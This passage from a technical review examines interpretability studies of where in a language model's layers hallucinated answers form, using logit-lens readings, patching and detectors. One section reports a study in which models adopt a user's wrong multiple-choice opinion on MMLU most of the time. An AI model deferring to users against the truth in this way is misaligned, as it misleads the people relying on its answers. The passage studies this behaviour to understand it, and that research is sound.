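The combined measure had almost no correlation with semantic entropy, an existing uncertainty score that measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. So the layers may well hold information about correctness that repeated answers do not show. But early stability alone gave weak results, which makes it doubtful that this information is simply how early an answer settles.

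A better test would use errors that the model makes with confidence. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia. If fabricated answers surface only in the last layers, "Sydney" should emerge later, under both lenses, than a correct answer to the same template that is equally probable and equally common. If uncertainty delays a token, the two should emerge at about the same depth. None of the studies that report late or unstable hallucinations makes this comparison, so uncertainty explains their curves at least as well as falsehood does.

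## The view that the right answer is present earlier and then overwritten

When a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a lens might show "Canberra" in first place in the middle layers and "Sydney" only near the end. The wrong answer would appear late, as on the previous view, but it would replace a right answer that the middle layers already held.

The overwriting view requires the true token to rank first in the middle layers. A probe that decodes the truth from a middle layer doesn't establish this, because the token may rank 500th there. Late changes of the top token also occur in correct outputs, so a few examples can't show that overwriting is the usual cause of errors.

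### False examples in the prompt

The best-known evidence comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). The researchers used few-shot prompts, which show a model solved examples of a task before the case it has to solve. A prompt for judging reviews might contain 40 reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative". In one version, all the labels were right. In the other, the researchers swapped them by a fixed rule, so every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative review "Positive".

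They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets. Their accuracy measure compares only the permitted labels, not the whole vocabulary, and corrects for a model's general preference for some labels. With 40 examples, false labels lowered the accuracy of the 28-layer GPT-J by 28 percentage points. Most of this drop came from GPT-J imitating the false labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it became about twice as likely to choose the label that the false rule prescribed.

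The logit lens then showed that accuracy was similar under true and false labels in the early layers, but later rose under true labels and fell under false ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the one at which the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. It was between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 for Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 for Llama-2-7B.

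If late layers replace correct labels with false ones, stopping the model early should improve accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of three models after removing either everything past a chosen layer (layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX), only the attention past that layer, or only the MLPs past it.

| Model | Labels in prompt | Full model | Late layers removed | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed |
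|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | True | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | True | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | True | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Under false labels, GPT-J is 10 points more accurate at layer 16 than at the final layer, so in at least 10% of cases the right label was ahead at layer 16 and behind at the end. The corresponding difference for GPT-NeoX is under one point, less than the standard error of about 1.5. Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the accuracy lost to false labels, because the accuracy gap between true and false labels was already 16 points at layer 16. More than half of the answers under false labels were wrong at that layer.

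Removing only the attention from GPT-J's late layers helped as much as removing the layers entirely, while removing only the MLPs hardly helped. This makes sense if the model copies the false labels, since only attention can fetch them from earlier in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible (each layer has several heads, which attend to the text in parallel). They used a toy task, sorting words into plants, sports and animals, to pick the five heads in GPT-J that attended most selectively to the labels of earlier examples from the same class.

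Zeroing these five heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between true and false prompts by 38.9% on average over the 14 real datasets. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of the chosen heads and found that they raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. For random sets of heads, the difference averaged −0.04.

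This is good causal evidence that late components can displace a right answer. It does not depend on the logit lens alone, since Belrose and colleagues later observed the same pattern with the tuned lens, including in a BLOOM model. But the heads copied the falsehood from the prompt, which supplied it dozens of times. A closed-book question, which the model has to answer from its parameters alone, contains no false label to copy.

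It is also debatable whether the copied label is an error, since after 40 consistently swapped labels, another swapped label is probably the best prediction of how the text continues. Halawi and colleagues considered a related objection, that the model simply learns new names for the classes. When they replaced the sentiment labels with "A" and "B", stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy. The middle layers had therefore used the meanings of the labels, which supports the claim that those layers carried the truth but leaves open whether the last layers did anything wrong.

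Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets across the models even when the labels were true, so false labels do not explain all of the accuracy lost in the late layers.

### From "black" to "red"

In image description, the wrong word can come from the model itself. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a vision-language model calls a black apple red. This is the clearest published case of a right answer that ranks first for many layers and then loses that rank.

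In the first two layers, the model's attention covers nearly the whole image, and the top tokens at the position of the colour word have little to do with the image. Up to layer 16, attention to the instruction and the image mostly increases, and colour words begin to appear among the candidates. Around layer 17, attention concentrates on the apple and "black" becomes the top candidate. It remains so until the final two layers, where "red" replaces it.

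"Red" had been among the weaker candidates for many layers, though it seems to appear suddenly if you look only at the top tokens. The residual stream is a sum, so a token that receives modest support repeatedly can beat one that received strong support once. This is how "red" could overtake "black" without ever being the top token in an attention or MLP output.

For example, suppose that six components write to the stream in turn, with no normalization. The first adds 5.5 to the logit of "black". Each of the other five adds 2 to a different word, such as "apple" or "fruit". All six also add 1 to "red". After five components, "black" leads "red" by 5.5 to 5. After the sixth, "red" leads by 6 to 5.5. The lens shows an abrupt switch at the end, even though no component had "red" as its top token and the last one added no more to it than the others did.

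If this account is right, a search that checks only the top token at each layer misses earlier signs of the fabricated answer. The emergence layer of "red" would be one of the last two layers with k = 1, and probably a much earlier one with k = 5.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a token is probably a hallucination if it never ranks first in any attention or MLP output, since correct tokens such as "brick" typically rank first in at least one. They illustrate this with examples but do not report how often it holds. In text-only recall, Geva and colleagues found that no attention output ranked the answer first in nearly a third of GPT-2's correct completions. MLP outputs may have done so in those cases, but the figure is a reason to doubt that only errors accumulate gradually.

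Although "black" had a long lead, the model may not have been using it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that the logit lens shows what information a vector contains, which may differ from what the model relies on. *MicroLens* (2026), which combines the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, gives an example. In questions where the model must first work out which state Dallas is in, "Texas" is readable at the token "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there redirects the answer 92% to 98% of the time. "Texas" is just as readable at the last token in later layers, but swapping it there almost never changes the answer, because the model has already used the information.

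The case for "black" is somewhat stronger because it is a candidate for the output rather than an intermediate step. Halawi and colleagues point out that the logit lens reads along the directions the model uses to decode its final output, which makes a high lens score more meaningful than a high probe score. The edits in *MicroLens* are consistent with this, since changes along the logit lens's directions could set a token's output from layers 6 to 8 onwards. Erasing "black" at layer 20 and measuring how much sooner "red" ranks first would show whether the lead mattered in this case.

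### Words that the text suggests without the image

The steady support for "red" likely comes from the language prior, which is what the model would predict from the text alone. Apples in text are more often red than black. Researchers measure this influence by running the model with and without the image and comparing the predictions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Can See?*, also come closest to measuring how often overwriting happens. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and collected every object it mentioned that was not in the photograph. For each one, they gave the model the image and the text preceding the object's name, then read the next-token prediction at every layer. In one example, the text was "Additionally, there is a", which the model had originally continued with "car".

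The candidates were the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Wang, Chen and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least one candidate was true of the image. In these cases, true candidates were more probable than the hallucinated one mainly between layers 20 and 28. In one description, "umbrella" and "blue" were highly probable from layer 18, but their probabilities fell sharply from about layer 30 as those of "bird" and "green" rose.

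They also took the candidate with the highest probability at any layer in a given range and checked whether it was true. It was true in 61.69% of cases for layers 20 to 28 and in 71.14% for layers 15 to 28. So when a true word was among the candidates, it usually reached the highest probability of any candidate in the middle-to-late layers.

These percentages don't apply to all hallucinated objects, because the filter removed the cases with no true candidate, which are the ones least likely to involve overwriting. The task is also lenient, because any visible object is a true continuation of "there is a". Several true words can therefore compete with one false one, whereas a question about a capital has only one right answer.

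When the researchers removed the image, 91.05% of the hallucinated tokens were still among the candidates. This fits the idea that the language prior promotes them. The evidence would be stronger with the same figure for correctly named objects, since some of those, such as a table in a kitchen, are also easy to guess from the text.

Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations*, track the influence of the prior across layers. They compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the image, so a high value means the image changes the prediction at that layer. In their main example, a 32-layer model mentions a "truck" where the true word is "motorcycle". The probability of "motorcycle" starts to rise at layer 22, peaks at layer 23 and drops to a minimum at layer 24. The probability of "truck" rises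 from layer 23 and peaks at layer 24, both with and without the image. The divergence rises and falls with the probability of "motorcycle".

This resembles a language prior suppressing a visual fact, but it differs from the case of the apple. The true word, "motorcycle", rises for only a layer or two before the false word, "truck", replaces it. "Truck" peaks eight layers before the output, so the last layers don't produce the error.

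At another point in the same example, the probability of "motorcycle" rises at layer 21 and declines at layer 31, where "and" becomes more probable. Zhou and colleagues treat this as suppression too. But choosing "and" adds no false claim about the picture, and the late layers may simply have raised the probability of a different way to continue the sentence. Zhou and colleagues also count 170 cases in which their method found a true candidate with more support than the hallucinated one. They don't say how many cases they examined, so a rate can't be calculated from the count.

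Some visual errors probably involve no overwriting. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in the middle-to-late layers, and separates two causes of error. Sometimes part of the image resembles the object that the model wrongly names, and the hallucination disappears when the researchers mask that part. In other cases, the hallucination persists after masking and the model's attention drifts elsewhere, which suggests that the model names the object because it often occurs with others in the image. Only this second cause fits suppression by the language prior. In the first, the image itself is misleading, and the model may never have ranked the right object first.

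### Evidence from text alone

In all the image studies, attention can read the right answer from the input at successive layers. A closed-book question doesn't contain its answer, so models could overwrite the right answer often in image tasks but seldom in closed-book ones.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report overwriting in a text-only task. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word, where the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Accuracy was close to the one third expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, including when the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the last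 token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the right count from the probability of the model's final answer. This gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4% of suppression to the second-to-last MLP, 9% to the final attention heads and 8% to the final MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the suppression, about 7.5%, came from the final MLP.

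The gap can widen even if the right count was never ahead. Suppose "2" is right, and shortly before the output the lens gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.01 each because no digit is likely yet. If the final probabilities are 0.5 for "1" and 0.3 for "2", the gap has grown from 0 to 0.2, although the right answer has become thirty times more probable. A probe might also find the right count even if the model never computed it. If the vector at the word encodes its spelling, a probe trained to count one letter can add up the occurrences itself.

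The patching results are more direct evidence. Patching in the output of one final-layer attention head from a clean run consistently reduced Qwen2.5-3B's preference for the right count. Some late components therefore seem to make the right answer less likely. But the model can work out a letter count from the prompt, so the experiment still doesn't test recall.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each question in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers used the logit lens to compare the scores of the four answer letters at each layer, with and without the opinion.

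In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither version of the prompt produced a clear preference in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the right letter pulled ahead when the prompt left out the opinion, and the user's letter pulled ahead when the prompt included it. From about layer 19 the opinion dominated. Wang, Li and colleagues write that with the opinion present the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The opinion kept the right answer from taking the lead, which is not overwriting in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. Since the curves are averages, they could hide a minority of questions on which the right letter led and then fell behind. As in the experiments of Halawi and colleagues, the falsehood came from the prompt.

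Jiang and colleagues found that the right answer ranked first at some point before the output in 31% of failed runs. This rate is more relevant to questions with no false hint and no image, but it covers only facts that the model could recall under another wording. The share among all wrong answers is presumably lower, because a model that never learned a fact has no stored answer for later layers to overwrite.

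## The view that wrong answers form early, by the same route as facts

Overwriting can explain an error only if the right answer ranked first at an earlier layer. The model may instead retrieve the wrong answer as it would a fact, from what it has learned about the subject. Such an answer should appear at about the same depth as a correct one, and the layers before it should behave similarly.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. In one of their examples, Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text, and a model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". The paper counts this completion as correct, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago. The same association can lead the model to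 complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The paper contrasts this with "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model that has learned nothing about her may complete with "Portland" because it is a plausible American city.

"Chicago" is an associated hallucination, a wrong answer that depends on what the model has learned about the subject. "Portland" is an unassociated hallucination, which depends little on the subject and mostly on the form of the question.

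### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues used people from Wikidata, a public database, rather than cities in their experiments. They tested recall of each person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth with prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers, answered 3,506 of the 12,293 prompts correctly.

To sort the errors, they ran each prompt again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, so that later positions could not use information from the name. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions of the two runs. If the divergence was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. This gave 1,406 associated hallucinations (about 16%) and 7,381 unassociated ones. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the associated share was about 14%.

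These shares depend on a high threshold, the average divergence for correct answers. Unless the divergences are very unevenly distributed, about half of the correct answers would also fall below it. An error can therefore depend on the subject as much as a typical fact does and still count as unassociated.

The test also partly measures confidence. Suppose a model gives one name a probability of 0.9, and blocking attention to the subject lowers this to 0.01 while all other tokens keep their relative proportions. The divergence is about 0.50 nats. If the name started at 0.1 and also fell to 0.01, the divergence would be only about 0.02. The name loses at least 90% of its probability in both cases, but the second error would almost certainly count as unassociated. Cheang and colleagues found that the output distributions were concentrated for correct answers and associated errors, and spread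 over many candidates for unassociated ones. They attribute this to how strongly the model draws on the subject, which is plausible, but sorting errors by divergence would produce some of the difference anyway.

The mix of errors varies greatly with the popularity of the subject, which Cheang and colleagues measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular of three groups, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors thus made up about 1% of errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, the overall figure of 16% is probably too low for ordinary use, although unassociated errors were more common even in the most popular group.

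Blocking attention to a person's name can shift the output a lot even if the model has learned nothing about the person, because the name itself is a clue. A Russian name, for example, makes a Russian father's name more likely, whoever the person is. Cheang and colleagues excluded relations such as citizenship because models can often guess them from the name, but models can also guess relatives' names this way, though less reliably. The popularity figures suggest that such guesses aren't the main source of associated errors, since clues in a name would help just as much with obscure people.

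### How similar are associated errors to facts?

Cheang and colleagues then disturbed each stage in the three-step account of recall separately. They corrupted the vectors at the subject's tokens, blocked attention from the last position to the subject over windows of five layers, and corrupted the vectors at the last position. Correct answers and associated errors were sensitive to the same stages at similar depths. The effects were much weaker for unassociated errors.

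Part of this result is circular, because errors that count as associated because they respond to blocked attention will respond when it is blocked again. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the other two interventions as independent checks. But the check at the subject is less independent than it seems, because information there can reach the last position only through attention. If blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the subject's vectors will usually change it too. The check at the last position avoids this problem, but it uses the same divergence measure, which reacts more strongly to confident predictions.

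Measurements that don't involve the output are more convincing. Cheang and colleagues compared the lengths of the vectors at the subject's tokens, because earlier work had found longer vectors for entities that occur more often in training. The average length for associated errors stayed close to that for correct answers across the layers, while the average for unassociated errors was smaller in nearly all layers, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. They also measured how well an MLP's input aligns with the strongest directions in its output weights, because a poorly aligned input produces a small output. In both models, alignment was clearly worse for unassociated errors than for associated ones at the layer where the lengths differed most.

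So the model seems to have learned more about the subjects of associated errors. That alone doesn't show it retrieved the wrong answer from this knowledge, since a model can store a lot about a person and still guess her mother's name. The blocking test makes a pure guess less likely, because blocking the model's access to the subject changed the answer. Together, the two findings support the claim of a shared route better than either does alone.

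Cheang and colleagues also provide some evidence about timing. They measured the cosine similarity between last-position vectors within each group. In the early layers, it was about 0.9 for all three groups, as expected for prompts that share a few templates. From the middle layers onward, the vectors for different subjects moved apart. By layer 25, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

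At layer 25, the vectors behind associated errors already differed from one subject to another as much as the vectors behind correct answers did. If no information about the subject had contributed to these errors before the last two layers, their vectors should still have looked alike at that point. However, Cheang and colleagues used no lens, so they didn't observe when the wrong name became readable. The vectors at layer 25 could contain only general information about the person, such as nationality and century, with later layers choosing the name.

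Low similarity within two groups also doesn't mean that the groups resemble each other, so Cheang and colleagues tested this separately with the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close each point is to its own group and to the other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers, while associated errors scored 0.002. A breakdown by relation would make the 0.40 easier to interpret, because a group with many birth dates would form a cluster whether the dates were true or false.

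### Detecting associated errors

If associated errors and facts follow the same route, detectors should confuse them. Cheang and colleagues trained or tested several detectors on correct answers mixed with only one kind of error. The table gives the average AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B over five random splits of the data.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last-position vector, final layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
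| Vectors at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The score of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the final layer contains some information that separates associated errors from facts. The title's suggestion that models do not "really know" is therefore somewhat too strong. A different layer or position might give a better score, but 0.69 is far below 0.93. A detector tested on both kinds of error together can look reliable mainly because unassociated errors are common and easy to find.

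In the earlier studies of late hallucinations, uncertainty could have delayed the wrong answers. Answer probability separates associated errors from correct answers no better than guessing, so the two are about equally probable, and both come from the same four templates. Comparing them is therefore close to the matched comparison that the earlier studies lacked. In this comparison, associated errors resemble facts in the strength of the subject's vectors and the spread of vectors at the last position.

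Attempts to train the model to refuse gave a similar result. In one version, Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, which they replaced with refusals, and 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions that it had answered correctly, so it treated associated errors almost the same way as facts. When they trained it to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind, evidently because it had learned no feature that those errors share.

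These comparisons may all depend on how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided sorting by controlling the strength of the association themselves. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small GPT-2-like models on half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with a chosen probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ increased, probes and confidence measures became worse at detecting false answers, and models trained to refuse questions about unknown people refused less often. This confirms that learned associations can make errors harder to detect. It is weaker evidence for a shared route, because the model associates the attribute with the surname and has learned no facts about the person.

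In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related split in 12 models. They tested whether blocking attention to the question changed a probe's verdict. Again, the verdicts that changed tended to be about better-known entities.

### Where recall fails

A model may follow its usual route to a fact part of the way and then go wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to find where this happens in Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts and took the most probable capitalized token as the model's answer. This excludes replies such as "not clear from the provided biographical information", which complicated the results of Jiang and colleagues, but it may also assign the model an answer it would not have given if any token were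 allowed.

Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They classed an error as an enrichment failure if the right answer did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, meaning the MLPs had not supplied enough information about the subject. They classed the other errors as extraction failures, meaning attention had later failed to select the right answer. Extraction failures accounted for 78% of errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

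The top 1% is a generous standard. In Llama-2, it includes the 320 highest-ranked tokens, so a right answer in 300th place counts as available. Geva and colleagues showed that a model can recall a fact without the answer ranking high at this position, so the standard is reasonable for recall. But meeting it isn't evidence of overwriting, because the right answer may never have come close to first place at the last position.

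To test the classification causally, Yu and colleagues compared three runs of each prompt:

1. They ran the prompt normally, stored the output of every MLP and attention module, and recorded how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer to the right one.
2. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, and kept only the noise samples that made the model prefer the right answer.
3. They kept the noise but put back one module's output from the first run. If the preference moved back towards the wrong answer, that module contributed to the error.

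The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the swap in the third run, and in places describes moving outputs from the truthful run into the failed one. Swapping in either direction tests which modules matter. The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper-layer attention at the last position for extraction failures.

The result for enrichment failures is harder to interpret. Random noise can't supply a missing fact, so when it makes the right answer more probable than the wrong one, it may only have weakened the wrong one. The model still preferred the wrong answer in about 86% of noise samples, compared with 45% for extraction failures. The lower figure fits the idea that, in extraction failures, the right answer was already available to the model.

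Extraction failures are not necessarily associated hallucinations, because the two classifications use different criteria. Yu and colleagues classify errors by whether the right answer was available at the subject, while Cheang and colleagues classify them by whether the wrong answer depended on the subject. A model could have the right answer available, fail to extract it, and produce a guess that doesn't depend on the subject, which would be both an extraction failure and an unassociated hallucination. In support of equating the two categories, Yu and colleagues found that the subjects of extraction failures had a stronger association with the wrong answer (1.69, as the inner product of the input embeddings) than with the right one (1.17), but the same order held for enrichment failures, at 0.81 and 0.47.

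The uncertainty figures don't match either. Associated hallucinations have concentrated output distributions, but Yu and colleagues report an average entropy of 4.76 for extraction failures and 4.54 for enrichment failures. They also describe enrichment failures as the less certain kind, although extraction failures have the higher average entropy.

The cause of an error and the wrong answer can also appear at different depths. If the lower MLPs supply nothing about an obscure person, the failure occurs early in the network, but the model might still choose a name only near the output. Yu and colleagues therefore show that some errors have early causes, but the wrong answer could still appear late. Extraction failures differ because the faulty attention operates where the model would normally extract a correct answer.

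Errors in more complex tasks may be impossible to trace to a few components. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on a web page and asked it to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, the model invented an action, often one that targeted an element such as "Search". No small group of components accounted for these errors, and the best of many attempts to amplify attention and dampen MLPs corrected only 8.9% of them. Yet a probe on a middle layer (18 of 28) at the end of the prompt could predict an invented action with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything.

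### A gradual shift towards the wrong meaning

In some errors, the model takes a word in the prompt in the wrong sense. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, gave Qwen3-0.6B a prompt in which "river" makes clear that "bank" means a riverbank, but the model answered as if the word meant a financial institution. At layer 15, the logit lens mostly showed words such as "river" and "water" at the last position. By layers 23 and 27, "money" and "finance" had become prominent.

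The method takes the top tokens at each layer and arranges them in a graph. To decide whether one concept supports another, Bhatia and colleagues replace the prompt token most closely linked to the first concept and measure how much the probability of the second one falls. They summarize each layer with a contextual alignment score:

CAS = Σ |a(v)| over concepts that fit the context / Σ |a(v)| over all retrieved concepts

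Here a(v) is the cosine similarity between the layer's vector and the unembedding direction of concept v. In an invented example, if "river" has a similarity of 0.30, "water" 0.20 and "money" 0.10, the score is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83.

Bhatia and colleagues mark three points: the layer where the score begins a sustained decline, the layer where it falls below 0.8, and the layer after which it stays low. They call the second point "semantic inversion", but the name is misleading. If "money" in the example rises to 0.13, the score falls to 0.79, even though "river" and "water" are still well ahead. Only the third point is good evidence that the wrong meaning has taken over.

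In this example, the shift was well under way by layer 23 of 28, which is hard to reconcile with a wrong answer that appears suddenly in the last two layers. But the right meaning was dominant at layer 15, so this isn't a clear case of a wrong answer forming early either. Of the accounts so far, the example most closely matches the slow accumulation that Lyu and colleagues described for "red" and "black". However, the prompt contains the word "river", so the word's appearance in the middle layers may partly reflect the input and doesn't necessarily mean that the model was about to give the right answer.

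Bhatia and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between the score and the error rate across their examples. They used the score at the final layer, where the lens matches the model's actual output, so the correlation doesn't show that errors are predictable from the middle layers. They also chose to retrieve enough concepts to include both the correct and the competing continuation. This makes sense for explaining a known error, but it makes the competing meaning more likely to appear than it would be in an open search.

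Another of their examples is closer to factual recall. A prompt describes Elon Ganor, an artist and technology entrepreneur, and the model answers "Elon Musk". The first name and the description both point to a much more famous person. Like an associated hallucination, the error depends heavily on the prompt, but the association belongs to a different man. The published graph covers only the final layer, so it can't show the layer at which "Musk" became the top answer.

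### Early errors in an audio model

The wrong answers that form earliest come from a model that processes sound. Fan, Li and colleagues studied Qwen3-Omni, whose text component has 48 layers, in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (August 2026). They gave the model each clip twice with the same multiple-choice question, once as sound and once as a caption the model had written. For one clip of a roar, the model answered "lion" from the sound and "wolf" from the caption.

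In 73 clips, the model answered correctly from the sound but incorrectly from the caption, presumably because the caption left out the decisive detail. Fan and colleagues used the logit lens to find the depth at which the wrong concept first became dominant in the caption run. The median was 12% of the way through the network, or around layer 6. The wrong concept first became dominant by 20% of the depth in 58.9% of the clips, and before the output layer in 84.9%. They note that correct answers first emerged at roughly the same depth.

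This result is striking because the caption contained too little information to identify the sound. If a model without the relevant facts invents an answer near the output, the wrong answer should appear latest for these clips. However, the setting makes early answers easier, because the wrong option was printed in the prompt and the model only had to choose it. Gupta and colleagues found that permitted options can reach the top ranks well before a model settles on one.

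The logit lens is also least reliable in the early layers. Fan and colleagues describe its readings there as noisy and limit their main claims to the middle layers, but the 12% depth for wrong answers is well outside that range. In some models the lens tends to return input tokens, so a printed option could also appear in the early layers before the model has done anything with it. The depths for wrong and correct answers were also measured differently. The 12% is a median over individual clips, while the figure for correct answers is the depth at which real sound began to give significantly better readings than silence across a set of clips. Using the same rule for both would give a fairer comparison.

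Fan and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time by replacing its output with its input, but this doesn't confirm the 12%. Deleting the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, while deleting any interior layer lowered it by at most 10. The model can apparently compensate for the loss of any single interior layer. The test measured overall accuracy and did not locate where wrong answers originate.

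Their patching experiment is more informative about timing, but it covers only correct answers. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly with sound and incorrectly without it, and copied activations at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without it. Patching roughly the first third of the layers restored the right answer in all ten clips, and patching the middle layers restored it in nine. Patching only the last fifth restored it in none, which suggests that the model had used the information from those positions by then. The same experiment on wrong answers could show whether "wolf" was influencing the output at layer 6 or was only readable there.

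### Errors that could still surface late

The hypothesis that fabricated content appears only in the last layers is most likely to hold for unassociated hallucinations. They depend little on the subject, and the output distribution is spread over many names. If the model assigns nearly the same score to twenty plausible names for a person's father, a small contribution near the output can decide which one ranks first. Enrichment failures, as Yu and colleagues define them, could follow the same pattern, with knowledge missing in the lower layers and the answer chosen much later.

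This would cover a large share of errors, since 84% of LLaMA's errors in the data of Cheang and colleagues were unassociated, and the share was about 71% even for the most popular people. But an answer that depends little on the subject can still appear early. The words "the name of the father" may be enough to make "John" a leading candidate by the middle layers, whoever the subject is. Such a default would have no factual basis but could still be stable across half of the network's layers.

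Associated hallucinations fit the hypothesis poorly. By layer 25, the vectors that lead to them already vary with the subject as much as those that lead to facts, and the model gives both kinds of answer similar probabilities. The model could still be selecting late from several things it has learned about Obama, but it could arrive at a true answer the same way. Extraction failures raise the same difficulty, because the upper attention layers involved in them also select correct answers.

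Most of the available lens readings for errors that resemble the unassociated kind come from Jiang and colleagues, whose failed runs also depended little on early processing at the subject. The model could recall the same facts when the question was worded differently, so weak dependence on the subject can result from phrasing as well as from missing knowledge. The two lenses disagreed about when the wrong answers appeared, so even for the errors that best fit the hypothesis, the measured depth depends on which lens is used.

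## Whether true facts are readable in earlier layers

The hypothesis requires wrong answers to appear late and right answers to be readable earlier. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the correct answer stayed outside the top 10 until the final layer for 85.9% of questions. The rate was 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27% for Mistral-7B. If these rates describe how models recall facts, a late appearance can't distinguish fabricated answers from true ones.

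In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Gao used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. For each question, Gao used the logit lens to rank the first token of the correct answer at every layer and recorded its emergence layer with k = 10. Gao concludes that facts exist in the middle layers only implicitly, spread across the residual stream, and "crystallize" into explicit predictions at the end.

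### Answers that never appear

Some correct answers never enter the top 10, and Gao assigns these to the final layer. In the results for Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of the 817 questions are in a single "final / never" row. This row includes both questions where the correct answer surfaces only at the output and questions the model would never answer correctly.

The second case is probably common. The main experiments used base models, which have had no training in following instructions. For Qwen, Llama and Mistral, the correct option was the most probable of the listed options on only 19% to 22% of questions. The conclusion depends on how often the correct first token reached the top 10 at the output, which Gao doesn't report. We can't infer this from the accuracy, because a model can rank the correct token fifth and still give a false answer a higher probability.

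In Qwen2.5-7B, the correct token appeared before the final layer on 115 questions. Suppose it was still in the top 10 at the output on all of them. The share of correct answers that appeared only at the final layer then depends on how many questions had the correct token in the top 10 at the output. If every question in the test did, the share is 85.9%. If 181 did, the number on which Qwen preferred the correct option, it is 36% (66 answers). If only the 115 did, it is zero. The published figures are compatible with all three cases.

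The default value also raises the averages. Gao stresses that facts emerge beyond 80% of the depth on average in every model, but those averages include the questions assigned to the final layer. The last column of the table leaves these questions out and can be calculated from the other columns. For Qwen2.5-7B it is 23, since 28 × 0.859 + 23 × 0.141 gives the average over all questions, about 27.3.

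| Model | Layers | Correct token not in top 10 before the final layer | Average emergence layer, all questions | Average emergence layer, final layer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 30.8 | 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 27.4 | 22 |
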